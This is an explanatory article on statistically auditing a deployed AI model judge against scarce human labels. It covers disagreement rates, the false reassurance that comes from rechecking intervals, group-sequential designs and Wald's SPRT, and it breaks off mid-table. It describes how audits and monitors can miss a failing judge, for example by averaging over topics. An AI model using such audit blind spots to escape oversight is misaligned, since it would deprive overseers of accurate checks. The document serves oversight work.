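# Sequential auditing of a deployed model judge against human labels

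## What is being audited, and what would count as a wrong conclusion?

A model judge is an AI system that scores or approves items in place of a human overseer. The items may be a chatbot's answers, search results, or actions that a software agent is about to take. Companies deploy such judges because their systems produce far more than people can read. A judge that did well in testing can still get worse in use, so some operators keep having people judge a small share of the items. In sequential auditing, the auditor compares each human verdict with the judge's as it arrives, and stops once the evidence meets a statistical standard set beforehand. Abraham Wald developed the basic method in the 1940s for industrial inspection.

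Some judges only grade outputs. In Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, the judge receives an answer and a rubric, and returns a justification with scores for factual accuracy, citations and clarity. Other judges decide whether a system's action can go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews each action of a coding agent and blocks the risky ones. Previously, the user had to approve actions one by one.

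### Why human labels are few

A human label is a person's verdict on an item the judge has also judged, and it serves as the reference. Labels are scarce because the operator uses the judge to avoid this labour. Dropbox's engineers, for example, labelled a sample by hand every few weeks. When the work is difficult, even one label takes a long time. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared finished pieces of work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

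Easily collected substitutes for careful human labels are poor. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many of them clicked by reflex. A reflexive click shows that someone was present, but it is weak evidence of what they would have decided if they had read the command.

### Measuring disagreement

For each labelled item, let D = 1 if the judge's verdict and the human label differ, and D = 0 if they match. The disagreement rate p is the probability that D = 1 for an item drawn at random from those the judge evaluates, and the agreement rate is 1 − p. The share of disagreements in a sample estimates p and usually differs from it slightly.

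D = 1 whether the judge accepts a bad answer or rejects a good one. *RouterWorld* (2026), a paper on routing questions between language models, compares its judge with the majority vote of six annotators on 150 answers and reports 92.0% agreement, or twelve disagreements. If "correct" is the positive class, the reported precision (0.98) and recall (0.89) imply that the judge rejected about ten good answers and accepted about two bad ones. An overseer concerned only about wrongful approvals would set D = 1 for those two and D = 0 for the other ten.

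Many judges give grades instead of a yes or no. The auditor then rescales the judge's and the human's grades to run from 0 to 1 and takes D as the absolute gap between them. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference counts as 0.25. The choice of D can change the measured disagreement substantially. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025), the judge's grade matched the human one exactly in 73.7% of cases and came within one point in 91.7%, so the disagreement rate is 26.3% if a one-point gap counts and 8.3% if it doesn't.

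Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If the judge and humans each approve 95% of items, they would agree on 90.5% of them even if they ignored the content, so an agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. Kappa is useful alongside the disagreement rate when one verdict is much more common than the other, but the disagreement rate is easier to track label by label because it is a plain average over items.

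Correlation is a weaker standard than either, since a judge that scores every item one point too low correlates perfectly with human scores without ever matching them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) screened 54 judges and found that 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed its kappa test.

### How well a real judge agrees with people

GDPval is a set of tasks from 44 occupations, built to measure how well AI models do paid professional work. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts read each request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. OpenAI then trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. Each comparison between a model's work and a human's is scored 1 if the model's is judged better, 0 if the human's is judged better, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between the grader's score and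 the expert's.

Over three runs, the grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time on average, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. In terms of D, the grader's disagreement rate was 34.3% and the human rate was 29.2%. These figures exclude 12 tasks that the grader could not handle reliably, some because they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python.

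On average, the grader was nearly as good as a person, with a gap of five points. But Patwardhan and colleagues found lower agreement when it graded outputs from OpenAI's more capable models, which they connect with a known tendency of models to favour their own answers. They still recommend using human experts as the main graders.

Agreement is higher when the rubric is narrower. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators each decide whether 30 model responses broke a given rule. Their verdicts matched the judge's in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (κ = 0.71), while pairs of annotators matched each other in 88.9% of 90 (κ = 0.76). Across 13 healthcare studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96, with a median of 0.83. It also cites a study in which the same judge scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match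 the majority. Whoever sets a limit on disagreement therefore has to choose the human reference first, and should know how often people disagree among themselves, since a limit of 15% would be unrealistic for GDPval's comparisons.

### Why a check before deployment is not enough

Most operators test a judge before they rely on it. Dropbox's *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance* describes the usual arrangement, in which a small, carefully labelled set of examples comes before labelling at scale. Such a test yields an estimate and a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. *RouterWorld*'s twelve disagreements in 150 give an estimated disagreement rate of 8%, with a standard 95% interval from about 4.6% to 13.5%.

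That interval applies to one version of the judge and one population of items. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that a holdout test stays accurate only if later items come from the same distribution, which rarely happens in deployment.

The work that reaches the judge changes over time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, then tested them on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%. Across three base models and three training recipes, every judge did worse on the newer answers.

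The judge can change as well. Many judges run behind another company's interface, and *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) notes that the provider can update the model without announcing it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured the effect of one update by replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 while keeping the prompt and a pool of 300 research proposals fixed. The new version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals but still wrote a separate, specific rationale for each.

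Many changes do no harm, though. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that raising an alarm for every shift in the data would waste money, and that operators should instead monitor the quantity they care about. For a model judge, that is the disagreement rate. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a statistical software library, also requires the user to set the worst tolerable value in advance.

### A running example

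Suppose a judge gives 10,000 verdicts a day. Each day the operator draws 20 of them at random and gets a human label for each. The operator considers a disagreement rate of 8% acceptable and has set the limit at 15%. The operator accepts a 5% probability of each kind of wrong conclusion.

These thresholds are illustrative but not arbitrary. *RouterWorld*'s judge disagrees with people on 8% of verdicts and *EUDAIMONIA*'s on 13.3%, while the median healthcare judge, at 17%, would exceed the 15% limit. A rate of 8% means 800 verdicts a day that a person would have decided differently, and 15% means 1,500.

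The operator can extend a result from 20 items to 10,000 because the 20 were drawn at random. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, state the general condition: the probability of sending an item to a human may depend on anything known beforehand, but not on the label the human will give. In the example, every verdict has the same 1 in 500 chance of being sent. Labels from user complaints would fail the condition, because people complain about verdicts they dislike.

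One day of labels is weak evidence of whether the judge is acceptable. The expected number of disagreements among 20 labels is 1.6 at a disagreement rate of 8% and 3 at 15%. An acceptable judge at 8% will have three or more disagreements on about one day in five, and a judge at the 15% limit will have two or fewer on about two days in five.

### Two questions and two errors

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester rejects only when the data would be too improbable if it were true. The test's error probability is the chance of rejecting the null when it is true. An auditor can make two different mistakes, and the choice of null determines which one the test keeps rare.

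The alarm test checks whether there is enough evidence that the judge has become too unreliable. Its null hypothesis is that disagreement is acceptable, which in the example means p ≤ 8%. Rejecting the null means declaring the judge unsound. If that conclusion is wrong, it is a false alarm, and the operator retrains the judge or pays for extra human review unnecessarily. Podkopaev and Ramdas build their test this way, with the null that the error rate in use is no higher than the rate before deployment plus a tolerance. They require the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm to stay below a chosen level. A judge with 5% disagreement in testing and a tolerance of three percentage points would give the 8% threshold in the example.

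The reassurance test requires evidence that the judge is good enough. Its null hypothesis is that disagreement is at or above the limit (p ≥ 15%), and rejecting it means declaring the judge sound. Rejecting it wrongly gives false reassurance and leaves in place a judge that gives at least 1,500 contested verdicts a day. For oversight this is usually the worse mistake, because people are unlikely to look for a problem once the judge has passed.

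A judge's rate cannot be both below 8% and above 15%, so at most one of the two errors is possible for any given judge, and its probability is at most 5%. If the rate is 11%, both nulls are false. The alarm test may then establish that the rate is above 8% and the reassurance test that it is below 15%, and both findings would be correct. How to handle such a judge is a policy decision.

Because labels arrive day by day, the auditor also has to decide when to stop collecting them. A stopping time is a time to stop that is decided only from the data seen so far, such as "the first day when the total reaches 14 disagreements." "The day before the judge deteriorates" doesn't qualify because identifying it requires knowledge of the future. An ordinary test at the 5% level guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5% when it is run once at a sample size chosen in advance, but loses that guarantee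 if the auditor repeats it every day until a result is significant.

### Why a silent alarm proves little

Suppose the auditor follows that restriction and looks once, after five days and 100 labels. To keep false alarms within 5%, the alarm test needs at least 14 disagreements; at 13 the probability would already be 5.6%. For the reassurance test the same calculation allows at most 8. The binomial distribution then gives these probabilities:

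| Disagreements in 100 labels | Conclusion | Probability if p = 8% | Probability if p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | judge sound | 59.3% | 2.7% |
| 9 to 13 | none | 37.9% | 32.0% |
| 14 or more | judge unsound | 2.8% | 65.3% |

When a judge is exactly at the limit, the alarm fails to go off 35% of the time. An operator who ran only the alarm test and treated the absence of an alarm as approval would accept a false-reassurance rate of 35% while believing it was 5%. With the 20 labels from a single day, the rate would be far higher. The 5% guarantee limits only how often a good judge sets off the alarm. It doesn't limit missed alarms, which become more common with fewer labels, so an operator could make the alarm go off less often by cutting the labelling budget.

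The reassurance test does not have this weakness. Its null hypothesis is that the judge is unacceptable, and too little data fails to reject it. The drawback is that a good judge may need more labels to be approved. If its true rate is 8%, 100 labels are not enough in four out of ten audits.

An audit can also fail to raise an alarm because it averages disagreement across all the work. If disagreement rises from 8% to 40% on one tenth of the work and stays at 8% elsewhere, the overall rate becomes 11.2%, still under the limit. Li found this dilution in simulations of a related problem, monitoring a product's quality rather than a judge's agreement with people. When quality fell mildly in a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, even when it sampled 30% of the items. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the decline with the same sampling budgets.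 A finding that p is below 15% therefore applies only to the average verdict, and an operator with one especially dangerous category of work needs a separate limit, and labels, for that category.

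## Why does rechecking an ordinary confidence interval give false reassurance?

The error probabilities for 100 labels hold for an auditor who looks once, on day five. Few operators will wait until then to look. Labels arrive every day, a dashboard recomputes the interval overnight, and someone reads it in the morning. Each interval is valid on its own, but acting on the first one that looks good makes false reassurance more likely.

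### What a 95% interval guarantees

An ordinary (fixed-sample) confidence interval, like an ordinary test, is valid only if the auditor looks at the data once. If 1,000 auditors each collect 100 labels from the same judge and compute one 95% interval, about 50 of the intervals will miss the true disagreement rate.

Now let every auditor collect another 100 labels and compute a second interval from all 200. Again about 50 intervals miss. Some belong to auditors whose first interval missed too, but not all of them do, so the number of auditors who have seen at least one miss is now between 50 and 100. With the usual normal approximation it is about 83. A later look can't undo an earlier miss, so this number can only rise. In general,

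P(at least one miss in K looks) = P(first miss at look 1) + … + P(first miss at look K),

and the 95% guarantee doesn't limit that sum to 5%.

### A bad judge that passes

In the running example, the operator wants to know whether the disagreement rate is below 15%, so the natural interval is one-sided, running from zero to an upper limit U. The judge passes when U falls below 15%. With the exact binomial interval, this happens when a judge with a true disagreement rate of 15% would produce as few disagreements as were observed, or fewer, at most 5% of the time. If the first day's 20 labels contain no disagreements, U is 13.9% and the judge passes that day.

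Suppose the judge's true rate is exactly 15%. The auditor checks every evening and declares the judge sound the first time U is below the limit. The binomial distribution gives the following probabilities:

| Day | Labels so far | Most disagreements that still pass | Probability of passing if this is the only look | Probability of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
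| 2 | 40 | 2 | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 60 | 4 | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 80 | 6 | 3.5% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 100 | 8 | 2.7% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 200 | 21 | 4.1% | 14.5% |

The chance of false reassurance is at most 5% at any single check, but over ten days of checks it rises to nearly 15%. The audit continues after an unfavorable count but stops at the first favorable one, so one lucky day is enough to approve a bad judge. Half of the wrong approvals come in the first two days, on 40 labels or fewer, when a short run of agreement can pull the estimated disagreement rate far below the true rate.

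Rechecking also increases false alarms about a sound judge. Suppose the true disagreement rate is exactly 8%, and the auditor raises the alarm the first time a one-sided 95% interval lies entirely above 8%. With 20 new labels a day, the alarm requires at least 5 disagreements in 20 labels, 7 in 40, 9 in 60, 12 in 80 or 14 in 100. Checking daily for five days raises a false alarm 8.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a single check on day five.

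### How quickly the error grows

By 1969, statisticians knew that repeated testing raises the false positive rate, but not by how much, or whether it took a very large number of tests to matter. The standard figures come from *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data*, published that year, in which Armitage, McPherson and Rowe computed the probability of at least one "significant" result for binomial, normal and exponential data when the null hypothesis is true.

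Their tests are two-sided, so an estimate too far above or below the null value counts as significant. The table gives their results for a nominal level of 5%, as reported in Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003) and the online textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. The figure for two looks and the last column are direct calculations.

| Looks | Normal data, each look uses all data so far | Binomial data, a look after every observation | Independent tests, for comparison |
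|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | – | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | – | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | – | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | – | over 99.9% |

So the damage doesn't need a very large number of tests. Five looks nearly triple the error.

The binomial column is milder mainly because the first five looks can't produce a false positive. In a two-sided test of a fair coin at the 5% level, even five heads in a row are not significant. An auditor who looks only after every 20 labels doesn't have this protection, so the milder figures may not apply, even though an audit stream also consists of zeros and ones. R-bloggers' *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) describes an informal check of the binomial figures, in which 10,000 simulations reproduced nearly all of the published values, but only to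 the first significant figure.

When only one direction of error is dangerous, the auditor needs to convert the two-sided error probability to a one-sided one. For normal data, the interval is equally likely to miss above or below the true rate. A few streams produce both kinds of miss, so the probability of a miss in each direction is at least half the total. If the auditor checks an ordinary two-sided 95% interval 50 times, the probability that it lies wholly below the true rate at least once is therefore at least 16%, compared with 2.5% for a single check.

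### Why overlapping looks are less harmful than separate tests

The independent-test column is calculated as 1 − 0.95^K, because K independent tests all avoid an error with probability 0.95^K. GLIDE gives this formula for its monitoring problem, where the user computes a new interval from each new batch. The formula is correct when each batch is tested on its own and each test actually has a 5% chance of error.

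Treating each look as an independent test is too pessimistic for an auditor who pools all the labels so far. The estimate on day 50 shares 980 of its 1,000 labels with the estimate on day 49, so if the day 49 estimate was accurate, the day 50 estimate almost certainly is too. For a stable judge, the correlation between the estimates after m and n labels (m < n) is √(m/n), which is 0.71 between days 1 and 2 and 0.99 between days 49 and 50. The fiftieth look therefore adds very little chance of a new error, whereas a fiftieth independent test would be as likely as the first to produce an error in a stream that had had none so far.

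The adjustment based on the Armitage calculations assumes that the observations are independent. Ludbrook remarks that it assumes the interim analyses are independent, but ten independent tests would give an error of 40%. The published figure is 19.4% because the calculation follows the same accumulating data from look to look.

Pooling labels across weeks also dilutes recent labels with old ones, so a judge that has just declined can still appear accurate for weeks. Testing each week separately avoids this dilution, but makes the chance of at least one falsely reassuring result grow faster with repeated checks.

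### Why the error becomes certain in the end

A slowly growing error might still level off somewhere tolerable. It doesn't, and the reason is a theorem about random averages called the law of the iterated logarithm. Write Zₙ for the distance between the observed disagreement rate and the true one after n labels, measured in standard errors. A two-sided 95% interval misses when Zₙ exceeds about 1.96. At any one n this is improbable, but according to the law the peaks of Zₙ keep returning, forever, to the neighbourhood of

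√(2 ln ln n).

This quantity grows without limit, so it eventually passes any fixed threshold, including 1.96. An auditor who keeps rechecking forever will therefore, with probability one, see an interval that misses the true value. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) applies the same law to a continuously monitored trial, where the data will eventually cross any constant threshold measured in standard errors, however high it is.

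The expression grows very slowly, reaching 1.96 at about 920 labels, or 46 days in the running example, but 3 only at about 10³⁹ labels. These numbers describe the level to which the peaks return, and many streams miss much earlier by chance. Still, the slow growth explains why 1,000 looks bring the Armitage error to 53% and not to 99%. A stricter fixed threshold would protect an operator for any realistic lifetime of a judge, but someone has to work out how strict it must be, and for how many looks.

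If you recheck indefinitely, the interval will eventually miss the true rate, but a wrong approval is certain only for a judge at exactly 15%. If the rate is 16%, the observed average settles near 16% while the interval keeps shrinking, and after some point the judge can no longer pass. The risk is therefore greatest in the early checks, and the judges wrongly approved are mostly those just above 15% and those that happen to start well. A judge at 16% has a 5.4% chance of passing within the first two days, and a judge at 20% has a 1.2% chance of passing on the first day.

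### Simulated monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas compared checking a confidence limit once with checking it repeatedly. They generated yes-or-no outcomes with a true mean of 0.6 and computed a one-sided lower limit from the normal approximation, allowing 10% error. When they drew a new sample for each sample size and checked it once, the limit exceeded the true mean about 10% of the time, as intended. They then followed 1,000 streams of 1,000 outcomes each and counted a stream as a failure once its limit had ever exceeded the true mean. The failure rate soon passed 10% and kept climbing. A limit designed for continuous monitoring kept the error rate within 10% in both experiments.

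The GLIDE library's tests are closer to auditing a model judge because they combine many machine verdicts with a few human labels. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* simulates 250 streams of 100 batches, with 160 items and 40 human labels per batch. The true error rate is 30% throughout and the alarm threshold is 35%, so every alarm is false. The naive method computes a new 80% interval for each batch and raises an alarm when one lies entirely above 35%. The share of streams in which it has raised a false alarm rises steadily and passes the allowed 20% before the hundredth batch. That share stays near zero for the two anytime-valid monitors, whose error guarantee covers all the checks together.

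GLIDE describes the construction as conservative. Keeping the error rate near zero when 20% is allowed makes the monitor slower to detect real problems.

GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an AI assistant that invents facts in a constant 28% of conversations, below the limit of 30%. Each week, a model judge reads 100 conversations and people label 20 of them. Over 50 weeks, the naive check raises four false alarms, in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, and the monitor raises none. This is a single simulated history, and the two methods run at different confidence levels, so it illustrates the failure without measuring its frequency.

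In a second simulated history, the rate begins to climb after week 15. The naive check first raises an alarm in week 10, before anything has changed. The anytime-valid monitor raises one in week 38, when the true rate is about 55%. Replacing the naive check with a valid one reduces false alarms but may greatly delay detection of a real change, especially when the monitor averages over a long period of good results.

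### Looking only once

The simplest fix is to meet the original condition by committing to 100 labels in advance, ignoring the dashboard until day five, and testing once. The error rate is then at most 5%, and no method that allows extra looks can be more powerful than this test at that sample size.

With a single planned look, the operator must wait until day five for a valid conclusion, even if 8 of the first 20 verdicts are wrong. That look is often inconclusive, even for a good judge. If the operator then collects another 100 labels and tests again, that is a second look. Ludbrook describes the same habit in laboratories, where experimenters who narrowly miss significance keep running a few more experiments until they reach P = 0.05 or give up.

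### Dividing the error among planned looks

An auditor who wants K looks can use the Bonferroni correction, which runs each look at a level of 5%/K. This keeps the probability of at least one error across all K looks at or below 5%, because that probability is never larger than the sum of the separate error probabilities, however correlated the errors are.

A Bonferroni correction for five daily looks allows each test a 1% chance of wrongly passing a bad judge. On day five, the judge then passes with at most 6 disagreements in 100 labels, instead of 8. It can't pass on day one, because even a bad judge can have more than a 1% chance of zero disagreements in 20 labels. A good judge with a true disagreement rate of 8% passes at some point in the five days only about 35% of the time, compared with 59% for a single planned look. Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be because it ignores the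 overlap in data between looks.

Group-sequential plans use the overlap in data between looks to set a less strict correction than Bonferroni's. Statisticians developed them for clinical trials, in which a committee reviews the results a few times and may stop early. *Sequential Analysis* cites the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial, which had five planned analyses. Pocock's 1977 plan applies the same significance level at every look. To keep the overall level at 5%, it uses 2.94% for two looks, compared with Bonferroni's 2.5%, and 2.21% for three. For ten looks, the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's figure of 1.07%, about twice the Bonferroni level.

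In 1979 O’Brien and Fleming proposed being very strict early and relaxing later. Lan and DeMets list the thresholds for five equally spaced looks in a one-sided 5% test, in standard errors:

| Plan | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 3.92 | 2.77 | 2.26 | 1.96 | 1.75 |

A single test would need a threshold of 1.645. The O'Brien–Fleming plan ends close to that, so it loses little power, but it will stop in the first days only for an extreme result. This makes it sensible for reassurance, because many of the wrong approvals in the daily-check example came from the first 40 labels. For alarms, an operator might prefer Pocock's plan, which stops sooner when a judge is plainly failing.

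### Spending the error as labels arrive

Both plans require the number and spacing of looks to be fixed in advance. Lan and DeMets saw this as a practical problem because a committee may decide to meet more often, or slow recruitment may prolong the trial. They instead planned the *rate* at which the error probability is used up and left the dates open.

Let t be the fraction of the planned labels that have arrived. The auditor chooses a function α*(t) that rises from 0 at the start to 5% at t = 1. At the first look, the auditor sets the threshold so that the probability of a wrong conclusion is α*(t₁). At each later look i, the auditor sets it so that the probability of first reaching a wrong conclusion at that look is α*(tᵢ) − α*(tᵢ₋₁). The auditor can calculate each threshold from past and present looks alone.

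The simplest choice is α*(t) = 5% × t. In a plan for 200 labels, the first look comes at 20 labels and may use 0.5%. Even a perfect result on 20 labels is more probable than that for a judge at 15%, so the judge can't pass yet and the allowance carries over. Then the labellers fall behind, and the second look comes at 90 labels, when 2.25% is available in total and 2.75% remains for later looks. A function that approximates the older O'Brien–Fleming plan uses less than 0.6 percentage points of the 5% by the halfway mark, and one that approximates the Pocock plan uses about 3.1 points.

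### When a planned schedule is the better choice

When an audit has a known end and only a few looks, a planned schedule needs fewer labels than an anytime-valid method, because the anytime-valid method reserves some of its error allowance for looks that may never happen. As a rough comparison, for a two-sided 95% interval, the last of five O'Brien–Fleming looks uses a margin of 2.04 standard errors, while a common anytime-valid interval, based on averaging over a normal distribution of possible effects, has a margin of at least 3.03. An auditor needs a little over twice as many labels to make the anytime-valid interval as narrow as the planned one.

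Because it allows early stopping, a planned schedule of looks can also need fewer labels on average than a single test. *Sequential Analysis* gives the example of a two-look Pocock design with 90% power. Its maximum sample is 10% larger than for a single look, but its expected sample is 22% smaller if the effect is as large as planned. If there is no effect, the expected sample is 8% larger. Such a plan would suit a month-long acceptance audit with a weekly review.

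Error spending suits continuous oversight less well. It allows irregular batches, but *Sequential Analysis* warns that the timing of the looks must not depend on the results. Auditors easily break this condition by adding a check the day after worrying results or bringing a review forward after an encouraging run.

The lack of an end date is a harder problem because the fraction t can't be calculated without a planned total. Once the 5% is used up, the plan also allows no further looks. An operator could start a new 5% plan every quarter, but four such plans on separate labels can have an 18.5% chance of at least one error over the year.

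An auditor can divide one allowance among infinitely many looks, and Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two ways of doing so, with a look after every 25 outcomes. When they halved the allowance at each look, the lower limit stayed roughly 11 points below the average no matter how much data came in, because the required margin in standard errors grows about as fast as the standard error shrinks. When they shrank the allowance in proportion to 1/i² at look i, the limit approached the average. But both limits were looser than the anytime-valid one at every sample size in the comparison, and they were valid only at the scheduled looks.

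## How does the sequential probability ratio test choose between a sound and an unsound judge?

Error spending requires a planned total number of labels, which continuous oversight doesn't have. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that doesn't require one. After each label, the auditor either stops with a conclusion or asks for another label, and the limits on both errors hold however many labels that takes. However, the auditor must specify two exact disagreement rates to compare, which are 8% and 15% in the running example.

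### The procedure

The likelihood of a series of labels at some disagreement rate is the probability of getting exactly that series if the rate is correct. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, tracks the likelihood at 15% divided by the likelihood at 8%. A disagreement multiplies this ratio by 0.15/0.08 = 1.875, and an agreement multiplies it by 0.85/0.92 = 0.924. Sums are easier to follow than products, so auditors usually work with natural logarithms:

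1. Start a running score S at 0.
2. For each new label, add 0.629 if the judge and the person disagree, and subtract 0.079 if they agree.
3. If S reaches 2.94, declare the judge unsound and stop. If S falls to −2.94, declare the judge sound and stop. Otherwise, get another label.

Lauritzen (2004), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, treats the two hypotheses symmetrically and counts deferring the decision as a separate option. So if S has crossed neither threshold, the decision is deferred and the judge has not passed.

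One disagreement cancels almost eight agreements, because agreements are common at both rates and so carry little information. The test can fail a judge after five straight disagreements, but it needs at least 38 straight agreements to pass one. A judge with a 15% disagreement rate would produce such a run only 0.2% of the time.

S depends only on the two counts, so the thresholds can be written as numbers of disagreements. The table compares these with the daily rechecking of an ordinary 95% interval, which let errors accumulate.

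| Labels so far | SPRT: sound at or below | SPRT: unsound at or above | Rechecked interval: sound at or below | Rechecked interval: unsound at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | – | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| 40 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 60 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| 80 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| 100 | 7 | 16 | 8 | 14 |

On each of these days, the SPRT needs two more disagreements than the rechecked interval to raise an alarm. It is also stricter about passing a judge.

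### One audit by hand

Suppose the judge and the human labels disagree on items 3, 8, 9, 14, 18, 21 and 24, and agree on everything in between. The score then moves as follows:

| Label | Disagreements so far | S after this label | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| 14 | 4 | 1.72 | 5.6 |
| 18 | 5 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 21 | 6 | 2.58 | 13.3 |
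| 24 | 7 | 3.05 | 21.2 |

At label 24, early on the second day, the score passes 2.94 and the auditor declares the judge unsound. The labels are then 21 times as probable under a disagreement rate of 15% as under one of 8%. The observed rate is 29%, but this is a poor estimate of the true rate because the audit stopped when disagreements had been unusually frequent.

### Where the thresholds come from

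Let α be the probability of a false alarm when the rate is 8%, and β the probability of false reassurance when it is 15%. The auditor declares the judge unsound if the likelihood ratio reaches B, and sound if it reaches A.

Every series of labels that ends in "unsound" is at least B times as probable at 15% as at 8%, because the auditor stops only when the ratio reaches B. Adding up all such series gives

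P(declared unsound at 15%) ≥ B × P(declared unsound at 8%).

The left side is 1 − β, provided the test always ends, and the probability on the right is α. So α ≤ (1 − β)/B, and the same argument for series that end in "sound" gives β ≤ A(1 − α). *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves both inequalities. It also shows that the test ends, because at either rate the probability that it is still undecided after n labels shrinks at least geometrically.

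Wald turned the inequalities into equations and solved them for the thresholds:

log B = log((1 − β)/α) and log A = log(β/(1 − α)).

With both error rates set at 5%, B is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and A is 1/19, so the thresholds for S are ±2.94. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, uses the same thresholds, rounded to ±2.9, on charts of patient deaths. It also uses thresholds of ±4.6, for error rates of 1%.

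The equations are exact only if the score lands exactly on a threshold, and it usually overshoots. In the hand-worked example, the ratio ended at 21.2, past the threshold of 19. Lauritzen calls Wald's thresholds a very good approximation. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, object that the thresholds guarantee only that the two error probabilities sum to at most α + β, so one of them may exceed its limit.

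Lauritzen is nearly right for this audit. A single disagreement can carry the ratio past B by a factor of at most 1.875, and a single agreement can carry it below A by a factor of at most 1.08. With those limits, the inequalities put the actual probability of a false alarm between 2.7% and 5.0%, and that of false reassurance between 4.6% and 5.1%. Any excess over the intended error rates is tiny, though it falls mostly on false reassurance, the more dangerous error.

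An operator who wants a strict guarantee can replace the thresholds 19 and 1/19 with 1/α = 20 and β = 1/20. Fischer and Ramdas call these the conservative thresholds. They keep the probability of each error at or below its limit, even if the auditor updates the score only at the end of each day. In the example, they require only about two extra labels on average.

Fischer and Ramdas also recover some of the evidence that the test wastes when the ratio overshoots its threshold. Suppose the ratio is at 15, the alarm threshold is 20, and another disagreement would raise the ratio to 28. Their method counts that disagreement as reaching exactly 20 and uses the surplus to reduce how much an agreement lowers the ratio. In this example, an agreement multiplies the ratio by 0.971 instead of 0.924. In simulations with normally distributed data, the method needed 3.4% to 11.8% fewer observations. The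 saving was small with yes-or-no data from a simulated election audit.

The error limits set for disagreement rates of 8% and 15% also hold for every rate below 8% or above 15%, which matters because no real judge will match either rate exactly. A judge that disagrees 5% of the time tends to have a lower score than one that disagrees 8% of the time, so it sets off a false alarm less often.

### How many labels the test needs

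Wald's identity gives the average length of the audit. The average score at which the auditor stops equals the average number of labels multiplied by the average change in score per label.

At a true rate of 15%, the score changes by an average of 0.15 × 0.629 − 0.85 × 0.079 = 0.0270 per label. It ends near +2.94 in 95% of audits and near −2.94 in 5%, so the average final score is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0270 gives an average audit length of about 98 labels. At a true rate of 8%, the average change is −0.0225 per label and the average final score is −2.65, so the average length is about 118 labels.

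A fixed-sample test with the same two error probabilities needs about 218 labels by the usual normal approximation. At 20 labels a day, the operator would wait eleven days for that result and five or six for the SPRT's. Overshoot lengthens the sequential audit a little, but the average label counts stay below 122 and 128 even with the largest possible jumps.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose two error probabilities are no larger than the SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes describe this result as unexpectedly strong, because one might have expected that allowing longer audits of bad judges would make audits of good ones shorter.

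The theorem requires the labels to be independent and come from one unchanging distribution, and each hypothesis must specify that distribution completely. The comparison also uses the error probabilities that the SPRT actually achieves. Wald's thresholds give a false-alarm probability somewhat different from the intended 5%, so Fischer and Ramdas point out that they don't guarantee the shortest test for an operator who asked for 5%. The theorem also doesn't cover the length of the longest audit, or a judge whose rate is neither 8% nor 15%.

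### A judge between the two rates

At a rate of about 11.2%, the upward and downward steps balance and the score has no tendency to move in either direction. Wald's approximation, which ignores overshoot, gives the following results for different judges:

| True disagreement rate | Probability of "unsound" | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 67 |
| 8% | 5% | 118 |
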